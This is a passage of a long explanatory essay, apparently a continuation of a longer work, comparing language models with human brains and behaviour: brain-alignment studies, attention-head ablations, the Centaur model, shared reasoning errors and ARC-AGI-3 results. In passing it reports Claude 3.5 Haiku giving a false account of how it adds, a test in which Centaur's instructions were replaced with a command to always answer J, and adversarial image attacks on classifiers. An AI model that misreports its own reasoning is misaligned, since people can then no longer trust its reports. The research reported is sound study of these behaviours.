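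In *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, Kauf and colleagues obtained a similarity score of about 0.35 when they held out individual sentences and about 0.10 when they held out whole passages. They point out that whole passages are also a harder test because they introduce new topics, so the lower score doesn't mean that the extra similarity in the sentence test was spurious. They also found that similarity depended mainly on which content words a sentence contained and much less on its grammar.

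The group that raised the objection in 2024 re-examined three datasets in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (2026). They identified eight studies, including the 2021 study by Schrimpf and colleagues, that had shuffled sentences or words between the training and held-out data. Only one of the eight clearly reported this. When the group held out continuous stretches instead and used a standard method of fitting, the main 2021 results for trained models were no longer reliable. Left-to-right transformers did not match the brain better than other models, and better next-word prediction did not consistently go with a closer match.

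The group then built a very simple model from the position of each word or sentence and the rate at which words arrived. On two of the three datasets, it predicted brain activity about as well as GPT2-XL did. With static word embeddings added, it accounted for over 80% of the variation in brain activity that GPT2-XL could explain. Position and word rate alone accounted for essentially all the variation that an untrained GPT2-XL could explain. This largely explains an earlier finding that transformers with random weights also predict brain activity.

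The criticism of shuffling has persuaded even people who work on alignment. *Open reviews* (2025), on the website of Samuel Nastase, a co-author of the electrode study, agrees that shuffling is a mistake for this kind of data, but describes the affected results as belonging to a particular series of papers. The remaining disagreement is about how much the leftover match means. If simple features account for 80% of what a model explains, up to 20% might reflect context and sentence structure, which a list of words leaves out.

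Parra's study, partly a reply to the 2024 objection, used fMRI recordings of six adults reading 243 sentences. To check that the match wasn't a by-product of the transformer design or the training method, Parra tested three transformers that had learned to fill in missing pieces of protein sequences instead of missing words. They scored 0.03 or lower, while the weakest model trained on text scored 0.23. Parra also removed the networks' information about word order, and the text models' scores fell by as much as 0.4.

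The protein result shows that training on language matters, but critics of brain scores could accept this. A network trained on proteins has not learned word meanings, so it would also score lower than static word embeddings. The result therefore doesn't show whether the match comes from word meanings or from how the brain combines words. The effect of word order is more relevant, but it is harder to interpret because a network without this information is working outside its training conditions. Parra says that a fifth of the sentences were held out at a time, but not whether neighbouring sentences ended up on both sides of the split.

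Studies from 2026 suggest that the match is real but less informative than researchers had hoped. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports that transformers predicted activity across much of the brain in people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. But the layers that matched best were not the ones expected under two popular explanations, one based on how unexpected each word is and the other on how much the network compresses its information. The study concludes that the match may mostly reflect word meanings that both brains and models represent. Jia (2026) is more sceptical, and reports in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* that control analyses could explain every apparent match in the data examined.

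### Who did what to whom

Most of these studies used ordinary stories and sentences, in which the words and the structure change together. A sentence about a dog biting a man differs in both from one about a bank raising interest rates, so a model that ignores word order can tell them apart as well as any other model. In *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026) wrote sentences in which the words and the structure vary separately.

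The researchers started with six basic sentences, such as "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director", and made 18 versions of each. Some versions added details, such as that the cameraman was reluctant and the equipment awkward, which changed many words but left the event much the same. Others replaced a word, such as "brought" with "sold". The most important versions kept the words but swapped the participants' roles to describe a different event, as in "the director brought the cameraman to the equipment".

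Thirty people read all 108 sentences in an fMRI scanner, most of them four times, and answered occasional questions to show that they were paying attention. The researchers used RSA to compare their brain activity with several kinds of model:

- **Word average:** the average of the static embeddings of the words in the sentence, which ignores their order.
- **Transformers:** the activity of five transformer models, each turned into a single vector for the whole sentence. The researchers averaged the five results.
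- **Role model:** a separate vector for each role, such as the person acting or the thing acted on. GPT-4 labelled the roles, and the model then compared sentences role by role.
- **Meaning graph:** a diagram of how the parts of the sentence relate to one another, compared by counting matching connections.

The 108 sentences form 5,778 pairs. Across all of them, every model correlated positively with the brain's language regions, and the transformers did no better than the word average. The 918 pairs in which both sentences came from the same set of 18 were the harder test, because those sentences share many words.

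| Model | Correlation with language regions, related pairs |
|---|---|
| Word average | −0.204 |
| Transformers | −0.045 |
| Meaning graph | 0.047 |
| Role model | 0.070 |

The word average's result is negative for the same reason as in the dog example. It rates sentences with swapped roles as very similar, whereas the readers' brains responded to them quite differently. The transformers did much better than the word average but still rated swapped sentences as too similar. Before the study, Fodor and colleagues publicly registered their prediction that the role model would do best, the transformers next and the word average worst, which makes it less likely that they chose the comparison after seeing the results.

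Fodor and colleagues also asked 502 people online, and GPT-4, to rate how similar the sentences were in meaning. On the related pairs, GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.838 with the human ones, compared with 0.683 for the role model and 0.661 for the transformers' internal activity. A language model can therefore work out who did what to whom and use it to answer a question, even if similarities between transformers' sentence vectors don't reflect it well. The role model itself relied on GPT-4 to identify the roles. The researchers therefore claim only that transformers don't combine this information with word meanings in the way the brain does, not that they lack it.

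Even that narrower claim has limits. The transformers in the main comparison were mostly designed to produce one vector per sentence, and none was a recent chat model. The researchers also examined one newer model, the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, and found negative correlations in nearly all its layers. The two slightly positive correlations seemed to reflect sentence length and appearance. But RSA counts all the activity equally. If information about roles is stored in a small but influential part of the activity, like the concepts in the J-space, that information would hardly affect the measured similarity between two sentences.

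The brain data are also hard to interpret. The human ratings had almost no correlation with brain activity on the related pairs, so the scanner did not simply measure similarity in meaning as people judge it. Fodor and colleagues suggest that the tasks were too different, since the people in the scanner read one sentence at a time while the online raters compared two. The correlation of 0.070 is also small, and the meaning graph matched the visual cortex better than the language regions. However, the ranking of the models remained when the researchers controlled for activity in the visual cortex. The journal eLife's assessment of an earlier version, *When word order matters* (2025), called the finding valuable and the evidence solid, but noted that the sentences were highly controlled.

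### Removing the brain-like parts

Activity that resembles the brain's may have little effect on a network's answers, and as with probes, only an intervention can show how much it matters. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), Merlin and Toneva tested this by training language models to predict brain activity poorly while remaining good at predicting the next word in the same texts. These models did worse on a range of language tasks, especially those that depend on meaning and grammar. Merlin and Toneva conclude that alignment with the brain is crucial for strong performance.

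The experiment is good evidence that some of the information that predicts brain activity is also useful to the language model. But critics argue that much of this information is about word meanings. If they are right, training the language model so that the encoding model can't use this information would also damage how the language model represents word meanings. It would then do worse on language tasks whether or not it had processed sentences as a brain does.

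Researchers can also test individual parts of a network. *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain* found that different attention heads predict activity in different regions of the brain. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, measured the effect of removing the most brain-like heads.

Pinier and colleagues used puzzles in which a sequence follows one of eight abstract patterns and the last item is missing. In the pattern AAABAAA, for example, the next item is B, so "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat" continues with "risk". In an earlier experiment, people had solved such puzzles with pictures while the researchers recorded their EEG and eye movements. For each pattern, Pinier and colleagues averaged the signal from 17 electrodes at the front of the head over the 600 milliseconds after the eyes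 settled on a picture. They then calculated how much the signals differed between each pair of patterns.

Seventeen language models, with 3 billion to 72 billion weights, solved a version of the puzzle made of words or symbols. The researchers ranked every attention head in three ways. The brain ranking used RSA to measure how closely the head's activity matched the EEG. The causal ranking used activation patching, or a faster approximation of it, to measure how much the head's output raised the probability of the right answer. The concept ranking measured how consistently the head represented the abstract pattern when the words changed from English to German or to symbols.

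The brain and causal rankings were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.017 across the 17 models, where 1 would mean that the heads were in the same order. The researchers then switched off heads in the order of each ranking and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads.

| Heads removed first | Largest loss of accuracy beyond random removal | Share of heads removed at that point |
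|---|---|---|
| Largest causal effect | 42.6 percentage points | 12.5% |
| Most consistent representation of the pattern | 20.7 percentage points | 19.5% |
| Most similar to the EEG | 12.8 percentage points | 24.5% |

In the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, removing the top 125 heads in the causal ranking, 2.4% of the total, reduced accuracy from 71.5% to below the 25% expected from guessing. Removing the most brain-like heads had about the same effect as removing random ones. The brain-like heads did matter somewhat across models, since removing them reduced accuracy more than random removal did in 15 of the 17.

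The gap between 42.6 and 12.8 points is a slightly unfair comparison. The causal ranking selects heads for their effect on the answer to this same puzzle, so large damage from removing the top ones was to be expected. The comparisons with random heads and with the concept ranking are fairer, because neither selects heads that way. Resemblance to the EEG identified important heads better than chance, but less well than the concept ranking, which measures the pattern without using brain data.

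Pinier and colleagues found two common attention patterns among the most brain-like heads. Some heads attend mainly to repeated items, and removing them did moderate damage, at most 11.2 points more than removing random heads. Others attend to the odd one out, such as the B in AAABAAA. In all 17 models, these "novelty heads" attended to the same places that people looked at. But removing them never did more than 0.3 points more damage than removing random heads, and usually did less. One possible reason is that softmax forces every head to distribute its attention somewhere, even if the rest of the network makes little use of the result.

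The similarity to human gaze is also hard to interpret, because in five of the eight patterns the odd one out is the correct answer. The data can't show whether people looked at it because it was unusual or because they had worked out that it was the solution.

The study has other limits. Its measure of brain activity is a single averaged EEG signal, which may reflect looking and attention as well as reasoning, and eight patterns give only 28 pairs to compare. With so few comparisons, some heads will rank as brain-like by chance, which would weaken any link between the brain and causal rankings. When one head is removed, others may perform the same function, so a small drop in performance doesn't prove that the head was unused. Pinier and colleagues say that fMRI or other electrodes might identify different heads. They cite a 2025 study by AlKhamissi and colleagues that used a method borrowed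 from neuroscience to select language-responsive units in models. Those units were important to the model and more brain-like than random ones. The two results are compatible, because units that respond to language in general needn't be the ones whose activity best matches the brain during a particular puzzle.

### Why a match does not establish a shared procedure

An encoding model can perfectly predict one system's activity from another's even when the two work in different ways. Suppose a person adds prices in decimal, carrying digits, and a computer adds the same prices in binary, where 5 is 101 and 6 is 110. If some signal in the person's brain rises and falls in proportion to the total, an encoding model can predict it exactly by multiplying the computer's digits for each price by 4, 2 and 1 and adding the results. The correlation is 1 because both systems represent the total, but it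 doesn't show how either of them calculated it.

RSA can also make two systems look different when they represent the same information. In binary, 7 is 0111 and 8 is 1000, so they differ in every digit, while 7 and 5 (0101) differ in only one. A comparison of raw digits would therefore rate 7 as much closer to 5 than to 8. A computer that stores numbers in binary would look unlike a brain in which neighbouring numbers produce similar activity, even if both represented the same numbers. A poor match, like the one Fodor and colleagues found for transformers, is therefore evidence that two systems organise information differently, but it doesn't show that one of them lacks the information.

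Guest and Martin (2023) object to the usual inference that a network and a brain use the same procedure if their activity matches. Using the same procedure would probably produce a match, but there are other possible reasons for one. Both systems respond to the same words, and both may need to represent the same things to handle language well. Antonello and Huth (2024) propose a version of the second reason, in which training on next-word prediction produces features that are useful for many language tasks. Such a network could match the brain even if the brain doesn't learn or understand language by predicting words.

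Brain recordings so far give good evidence that language models and people represent some of the same information, especially about word meanings, and some evidence that this information appears in a similar order. Marr's algorithmic level also includes how each system gets from one stage to the next, which a correlation between activity patterns doesn't measure. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in their review of the field in *Linguistics and Human Brain*. They regard a match between model and brain activity as evidence that models capture dimensions relevant to human language, but want evidence from behaviour, timing and interventions before anyone claims a shared mechanism.

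Researchers can give people and networks the same test and compare their behaviour, although they can't intervene in a person's brain as freely as in a network.

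## Giving people and networks the same tests

Two test-takers can get the same score but miss different questions. Suppose a person and a network each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, they should both be right on about 64 questions and both wrong on about 4, so their results will match on about 68. If the results match on 90 instead, the same questions are probably hard for both. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of this, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected from unrelated mistakes and 1 is a perfect match.

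Some questions are hard by any method, so people and networks can make the same mistakes without using the same method. Researchers therefore also alter questions to see whether the answers change when they should. Someone who works out directions from a rule should do equally well whether the landmark is a city or a painting. Differences in effort can also help distinguish methods. A child who counts on her fingers takes longer over 4 + 5 than over 2 + 1, while a child who remembers both sums may not.

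Giving a person and a network the same test is also hard. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study that adapted Raven's matrices, puzzles in which people look for the rule behind a grid of shapes. The researchers replaced each shape with digits for its type, size and colour so that a language model could read the puzzles. The rule stays the same, but the model no longer has to notice which features matter by looking. Shah and colleagues also warn that a model can match people well on average and still fail in the few conditions an experiment was designed around, which are the ones that distinguish between psychological theories.

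### A model trained on people's choices

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes a large-scale comparison between people and a language model called Centaur. The researchers collected data from 160 psychology experiments, in which some 60,000 people made about 10.7 million choices, and turned them into text. Each transcript gives one participant's instructions, followed by what that person saw, chose and was told on every trial. In a typical experiment, the person repeatedly picks one of two slot machines and sees how many points it gives.

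The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a model with 70 billion weights, on this collection, called Psych-101. They kept the original weights fixed and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the total. The loss counted only the tokens that recorded people's responses, so training rewarded the model for predicting what people chose, even when they chose badly.

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They then tested it on experiments that weren't in the training data. One replaced a familiar story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, another had three slot machines instead of two, and a third tested logical reasoning, which Psych-101 didn't cover. The table converts each model's average loss into the typical probability it gave to the choice a person made.

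| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| New cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three slot machines | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | None available |

On experiments included in its training, Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one case. People tended to take longer to respond when Centaur spread its probability more evenly over the options, and this uncertainty predicted their response times better than the other models did. Fine-tuning also made Centaur's internal activity match brain recordings more closely.

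The specialised model for three slot machines was barely better than guessing, so the result there is less impressive than it looks. On logical reasoning, Centaur improved on Llama but still assigned a low probability to the answers people gave. Even so, a single model predicted behaviour across many experiments for which psychologists had previously needed separate models.

### What Centaur's predictions depend on

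Predicting someone's next choice can require very little knowledge of the task. Suppose a person picks slot machine A 55 times and then machine B 45 times. The rule "the next choice will be the same as the last" is right for 98 of the 99 choices after the first, even though it ignores the points.

Xie and Zhu (2025) argue in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that much of Centaur's advantage comes from regularities of this kind. They found that Centaur predicted choices better than specialised models even when they removed all information about the task. In other experiments, it did poorly once they removed the person's earlier choices.

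Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had done best. Without the instructions, it still beat the specialised models on all four. With only the list of earlier choices, it beat them on two. Liu and Ding also replaced the instructions with a command to always answer J, whatever else the text contained. Centaur mostly did not follow the command and again beat the specialised models on all four.

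Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions. The false order is weak evidence for this, because the transcript shows a person who isn't pressing J every time. Centaur is meant to predict that person's choices, so it should rely on the transcript over the order. The other two conditions are stronger evidence that it can succeed without knowing the task. But Centaur did significantly better with the original text than in any of the altered conditions, so it was using some of what the researchers had removed.

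Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, examined which information matters. They trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101 and tested eight of them on 27 experiments with parts of the text removed. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

R = (ln k − altered loss) / (ln k − original loss)

Here k is the number of options, and ln k is the loss from guessing, which is 0.693 with two options. If a model's loss is then 0.443 with the full text and 0.483 without the instructions, R is 0.21 / 0.25 = 0.84. Oh and Gobet found the same average R after removing the instructions.

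They then replaced the details of what people saw and what happened with vague phrases such as "a shape" and "some points", and cut the instructions to a list of the available responses. R fell to −0.12, which is worse than guessing. With only the earlier choices and that list, it was −0.26. Earlier choices alone had been enough on the two comparable tasks that Xie and Zhu studied, but not on average.

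The negative values also point to a problem with the test. A model that only lacked information could spread its probability evenly and score 0. Scoring below 0 requires confident wrong predictions, which the models probably make because the altered text is so unlike their training data. Some of the loss may come from the strange wording rather than the missing information, just as ablation can push a network's activity outside its normal range. And because these are smaller models trained in the same way as Centaur, the results don't directly show what Centaur uses.

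A second test by Oh and Gobet avoids vague wording by changing only the order of past trials. In one experiment, people chose the odd one out from unrelated sets of three objects, and shuffling the earlier sets hardly changed the models' predictions. The predictions did change when the researchers shuffled trials from another experiment, in which people chose between money now and more money later and each offer depended on the previous answer. The models had therefore learned something about when order matters, though the researchers tried only one experiment of each type.

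### Letting Centaur play by itself

All these tests give the model a real person's earlier choices. A harder test is to have the model continue from its own choices. This matters because the rule "repeat the last choice" predicts a person well, but would stay with the first slot machine forever if it continued from its own choices.

Binz and colleagues had already tried this on three tasks. In one, the horizon task, people choose between two slot machines with either one or six free choices left. Trying the less familiar machine makes more sense with six, because people can use what they learn in later choices. Centaur averaged 54.1 points per choice, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored uncertain options about as much as they did.

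Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, reached a different conclusion. In their simulations of the same task, Centaur didn't respond to the number of remaining choices the way people do, and its choices didn't improve the way people's do when it moved from exploring to using what it had learned. The two studies measured different things, and similar average scores can come from different sequences of choices. This explains only some of the disagreement, because both studies examined exploration.

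The researchers also gave Centaur two slot machines that paid out 80% and 20% of the time, and swapped the odds after 50 trials. People and animals usually change machines several trials after such a swap. Centaur shifted only weakly, and in some runs it never shifted. Llama without the extra training was worse at predicting individual choices but shifted in a more humanlike way. In a card-sorting test that Centaur hadn't trained on, the player has to work out a hidden sorting rule and adapt when it changes. Centaur kept using the old rule, or lost track of the right one, much more often than people did.

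Other critics looked for behaviour that would be impossible for a person. According to a news report quoted in ArnoldIT's *the human mind in software it is alive* (2025), the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people usually manage about seven. Science (2025) also reports criticism of Centaur's superhuman reaction times. The critics' paper, *Centaur: A model without a theory*, argues that nothing in the model imposes the basic limits of human cognition, and that successful prediction isn't an explanation.

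The digit result is good evidence about how the model does the task. A transformer can attend to every digit in its input, so it doesn't need the strategies people use to cope with limited memory, such as grouping digits or repeating them silently. Fine-tuning can teach it how often people forget in the experiments it has seen without giving it the memory limit that makes them forget. Nothing would then make it forget in a new situation.

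In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Pirolli and colleagues (2025) describe Centaur as a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. They note that a 2024 preprint called it the first true unified model of human cognition, a claim Binz and colleagues softened before publication in *Nature*. The published paper describes a predictive model of behaviour as a step towards a theory of the mind. Oh and Gobet suggest using such a model more modestly, to estimate how much of people's behaviour in an experiment is predictable at all. If a theory predicts much less than the model does, psychologists know there is something left to explain.

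### Shared mistakes in everyday reasoning

Centaur learned from people's answers to experiments. A similarity to people is more interesting in models that weren't trained to imitate participants, especially if it appears in their mistakes. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 46 language models and 142 people short questions about everyday events. One question was "The soup is on the table. Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets...", with the options "warmer" and "colder". The researchers counted "colder" as correct because the soup isn't on the stove.

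People were right only 71% of the time, and details that should have made no difference often affected their answers. For example, if Chicago is north of Ali and Ali turns around, Chicago is still north of Ali. People did better on questions like this when they were about distant places than when they were about nearby objects such as paintings, and so did the language models.

Gemma 4 12B, an open model with 12 billion weights, matched people most closely. The researchers sorted their questions into 11 categories and asked each in two ways, about the cause or about the outcome. Across these 22 groups, the model's scores correlated with human accuracy at 0.89. The match was weaker for individual questions, but it remained after the researchers accounted for how common the word sequences were.

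Inattention doesn't explain the human mistakes well. When the researchers retested a second group on the questions its members had got wrong, people often repeated the mistake and gave reasons for it. But some of these mistakes may be sensible readings of an odd question. With coffee on the table, 79% of people correctly said it would get colder when Ali turned on the stove, but with stew, fewer than 1% did. Someone who hears about a stew and a stove may assume that Ali is about to heat the stew, since there would otherwise be little reason to mention both. A language model trained on stories could learn the same expectation. That would be a real similarity in how people and models interpret text, but it wouldn't show that either is unable to reason about stoves.

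To find out what produces the humanlike answers, Studdiford and Lupyan examined the models' attention heads. For each question, they wrote three versions that changed an important relation, such as replacing north with south, and three that changed only an irrelevant detail, such as replacing a painting with a mountain. They then used activation patching to estimate how much each head's influence on the answer depended on the relation or on the detail.

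The researchers found both kinds of head. In Gemma, ablating the heads most sensitive to irrelevant details quickly made the model's answers less like people's. Ablating the heads most sensitive to the relation had less of this effect than ablating random heads. The same overall pattern held across 15 models. The researchers conclude that models give humanlike answers by matching patterns in the whole description instead of applying an abstract rule, and that people probably do much the same in everyday reasoning.

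The conclusion about the models is plausible, but the ablations may exaggerate it. The detail-sensitive heads tended to be in earlier layers, where damage affects every later layer. Removing them also reduced the models' accuracy more than removing random heads did, so some of the lost similarity could come from general damage. A comparison with random heads from the same layers would be fairer. The conclusion about people is less direct, since nobody can switch off the corresponding parts of a person's brain. Still, the study shows that a model's sensitivity to irrelevant details doesn't prove that it reasons unlike a person.

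The more capable models matched the human pattern of answers less closely because they avoided many human mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 answered 90% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.2 answered 87%. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), including Centaur critic Zhu, made a larger comparison of models before and after post-training, the stages that turn a pre-trained network into an assistant. They similarly found that post-training made the models' choices less like people's across model families, sizes and training methods. Models with only pre-training became more humanlike from one generation to the next, but newer models lost more of that resemblance in post-training.

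This fits Karpathy's view that different training pressures lead to different kinds of intelligence. Predicting human text rewards a model for reproducing human habits, including bad ones, while later training rewards useful or correct answers. So language models of the same design and size can differ in how humanlike they are, depending on their training.

### Thinking time and the length of reasoning

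Reasoning models write a chain of thought, and researchers can compare its length with the time people take on the same problems. De Varda and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, gave people and models seven kinds of problem, timing the people and counting the models' tokens. Problems that took people longer tended to need more tokens, both within one kind of problem and between kinds. Arithmetic took among the least time and the fewest tokens, while puzzles that involved inferring a rule for transforming coloured grids took the most of both.

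Nobody had trained these models to match human response times, so the result suggests that similar features make problems demanding for both people and models. But almost any step-by-step method takes more steps on a more complicated problem. A better test of whether they use the same method would compare problems of equal length whose difficulty depends on the procedure used. The sums 48 + 51 and 48 + 57 have the same number of digits, but only the second requires carrying. If the second sum took both people and models longer, and by similar amounts, that would be evidence that both carry.

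Shah and colleagues warn that a longer chain of thought doesn't necessarily mean more of the relevant kind of thinking. Its length can depend on style or the format a user requests. A model may also settle on an answer early and then write a justification for it. Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of how it adds is a small example of text that doesn't describe how the model reached its answer.

Researchers can estimate effort without a chain of thought by measuring how much probability a model gives each word. People usually take longer to read less predictable words, so this measure often predicts reading times. But larger models, which predict text better, don't necessarily predict reading times better. A larger model may predict a rare name or technical term quite well because it was trained on far more text than any person has read.

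### Mistakes that depend on likely answers

GPT-4's much greater accuracy at counting 30 letters than 29 is typical of a system trained to predict text. McCoy and colleagues (2023) looked for such flaws more systematically in *Embers of Autoregression*. One task was to decode messages in which every letter had been moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "stay here" becomes "fgnl urer". GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one.

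Someone who shifts each letter in turn should do about equally well on both kinds of message. GPT-4 instead seemed to combine partial decoding with expectations about what the message would be. People do this too when they read bad handwriting, but unlike GPT-4, a careful person can stop guessing when the task requires an exact procedure.

McCoy and colleagues returned to the question in 2024 with o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It was much more accurate than earlier models, especially on unusual versions of familiar tasks, but it still did better and used fewer tokens when the answer was likely. The difference in tokens complicates the comparison with human thinking time, because an unlikely answer can lengthen a chain of thought even when the procedure has the same number of steps. The results also suggest that reinforcement learning improved o1's procedures without removing the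 influence of next-token prediction. Newer models may have less of this weakness.

### Altered questions about other people's beliefs

Altering the questions can change how well a network does on tests of theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what other people believe or want. In the classic false-belief task, someone puts an object in one place and leaves, and somebody else moves it. A child who understands beliefs expects the first person to look in the old place. Keller and Eisenmann describe studies in which GPT-4 did as well as people on published tasks of this kind, but those tasks had probably appeared in its training data. On a newly written set of tests, it scored above chance but about 10 percentage points below people. On another set of 40 new false-belief tasks, it did about as well as six-year-olds.

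In 2023, the psychologist Tomer Ullman made small changes to the test stories that removed the false belief. In the original story, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so believes it contains chocolate. In the altered story, the bag is transparent, so the person can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 often still answered that the person believed the bag contained chocolate. Ullman took this as a reason to doubt that it had a theory of mind.

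Pi and colleagues (2025) offered a different explanation. According to Keller and Eisenmann, they found that many of the mistakes disappeared when the story stated what the change implied, such as that the person could see into the bag. The model might therefore be able to represent beliefs but fail to connect a transparent bag with seeing, which it had only read about. A person who misunderstood the word "transparent" would make the same mistake. But stating the implication also does some of the reasoning for the model. The corrected answers therefore show that it could use the information once it had it, but not that it would track someone's beliefs in ordinary situations, where nobody points out the relevant facts.

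On the stove questions, people also gave the answer that suited the familiar version when a small change made it wrong. A model's failure on an altered question suggests a difference from people only if people answer the same question correctly. Ullman's examples come from a model that has long since been replaced, so they are more useful for showing how to test models than for judging current ones.

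### Images that mislead only the network

The best-known mistakes that networks make but people don't are in image classification. In 2013, researchers found they could change an image so slightly that people saw no difference, yet a network confidently labelled it as something else. They used the slope of the network's error to find which pixel changes would increase it most. A few years later, Geirhos and colleagues showed people and classifiers a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. People usually called it a cat, but the networks usually called it an elephant. The networks had learned to rely on texture, which works well for ordinary photographs.

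Geirhos and colleagues also used the kappa measure to test whether classifiers and people made mistakes on the same images. In 2020, standard networks agreed with people little more than expected by chance, although different networks agreed well with one another. By 2021, the best networks matched or beat people's accuracy on most sets of distorted images, but their mistakes still differed from people's.

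Some of these differences have since become much smaller. In 2023, Dehghani and colleagues reported that a vision transformer with 22 billion weights chose the shape over the texture in 87% of such conflicts, compared with 96% for people and 20% to 30% for most earlier models. Networks' vulnerability to tiny adversarial changes has been harder to reduce. In 2024, when an attacker could alter each pixel slightly, one of the most robust classifiers labelled only about 74% of images correctly on a standard test with small photographs. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) found that such changes also affected people's choices when they had to decide, for example, which of two pictures looked more like a cat. But the effect on people was small, while the same changes could completely mislead a network.

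### A gap that closed in six months

A difference in performance can disappear quickly, as it did on ARC-AGI-3, a test the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The test consists of small games without instructions, so a player has to try things out to learn what the actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve every game, but the best language model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. That result seemed to support the view that networks can't cope with problems unlike those in their training data.

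By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that presents the game to a model and carries out its moves, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). These scores depend partly on how many actions a model needs compared with people, so 62.7% isn't simply the share of games it solved. The foundation doesn't publish the games behind these scores, so the models probably didn't memorise them, though developers can still train a model on similar games.

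On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with another harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the information a model keeps available as it works. The model was the same, so the 37-point difference came from the surrounding software. Much of what had looked like weak reasoning was probably difficulty keeping track of earlier observations. People also rely on memory when they play, and a network can seem to reason less well than it does if a test makes remembering awkward.

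The rapid rise is strong evidence that the March scores were not a permanent limit of neural networks, but much weaker evidence about how humanlike their methods have become. A person might guess an object's purpose from its appearance, while a model might test every action and keep careful notes, and both could finish in a similar number of moves. Researchers could learn more by comparing what each player tries first, how often they repeat an action that has failed, and whether people and models get stuck in the same games.

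## How brains and networks learn

Every network in these tests got its abilities from gradient descent. If brains also learn by optimisation, being a product of optimisation doesn't distinguish a network from a mind. The brain's nearest counterpart to a weight is the strength of a synapse, a connection between two neurons. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with experience, and neuroscientists widely regard these changes as the basis of lasting memory. They know much less about what determines which synapses change and whether they strengthen or weaken.

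### Is the brain an optimiser?

*Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (2016) proposes that the brain optimises cost functions, another name for losses. On this view, the neurons in a brain area can change to get better at the role the cost function defines for them. One piece of evidence is that people move in ways that nearly minimise effort and the risk of injury.

Good performance is weak evidence that a brain optimises as it learns, because evolution could have built in much of the solution. However a rat's brain changes, a researcher can also find some score afterwards that the change improved, as Dherin and colleagues pointed out for changes to a network's weights. The hypothesis that brains learn by optimising is testable only if researchers fix the score in advance and explain how information about which change would improve it could reach a synapse.

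If the brain optimises anything as it learns, it must be something the brain can detect within a lifetime, such as wrong predictions, rewards or wasted effort. Natural selection favours animals that leave more descendants, but synapses cannot measure that, so the brain is unlikely to learn by optimising the same quantity.

### The credit assignment problem

An error in the output doesn't show which connections caused it. Working out how each one should change is called the credit assignment problem, and backpropagation solves it exactly for artificial networks. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input x by a weight u and then multiplies the result by a second weight v. With x = 1, u = 2 and v = 3, the output is 6. If the correct answer is 10, the error is 6 − 10 = −4. With half the squared error as the loss, the slopes are:

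slope for v = error × ux = −4 × 2 = −8

slope for u = error × vx = −4 × 3 = −12

Both slopes are negative, so both weights should rise. But the slope for u depends on v, the weight of a different connection. If v were −3, the output would still be too low, but u would have to fall. A synapse in u's position would need information about both the error at the output and the strength of a synapse elsewhere.

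A computer can look up both numbers, but a synapse has no known way to do so. García Fernández, Ahmad and van Gerven (2025), in *A Unified Perspective on Optimization in Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, list further obstacles to backpropagation in the brain. Backpropagation has separate phases for computing an answer and learning from it, and it needs a specific error for each neuron. It also requires outputs that change smoothly, whereas biological neurons communicate in all-or-nothing spikes.

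Some researchers have therefore looked for methods that need less information. In one, called feedback alignment, errors travel back through fixed random connections instead of exact copies of the forward weights. The forward weights gradually adapt until these crude signals become useful. But in 2018, Bartunov and colleagues found that this method and several related ones did much worse than backpropagation on difficult image-recognition tasks.

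### Error signals in dendrites

Another proposal relies on the shape of the cortex's large pyramidal neurons, which receive input on branching fibres called dendrites. Signals from the senses mostly arrive near the cell body, while feedback from other areas mostly arrives on the dendrites farther away. A neuron might therefore receive its ordinary input and its error signal in different places, without needing a separate phase for learning.

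*'Backpropagation and the brain' realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (2026) develops a detailed model in which some neurons carry error signals and learning is continuous. An adjustable setting controls how strongly these signals influence the other neurons' activity. When the influence is weak, the model learns much as backpropagation does. When it is strong, the signals push the other neurons towards the activity they should have had, and those neurons learn from that target.

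### Settling on an answer before changing the connections

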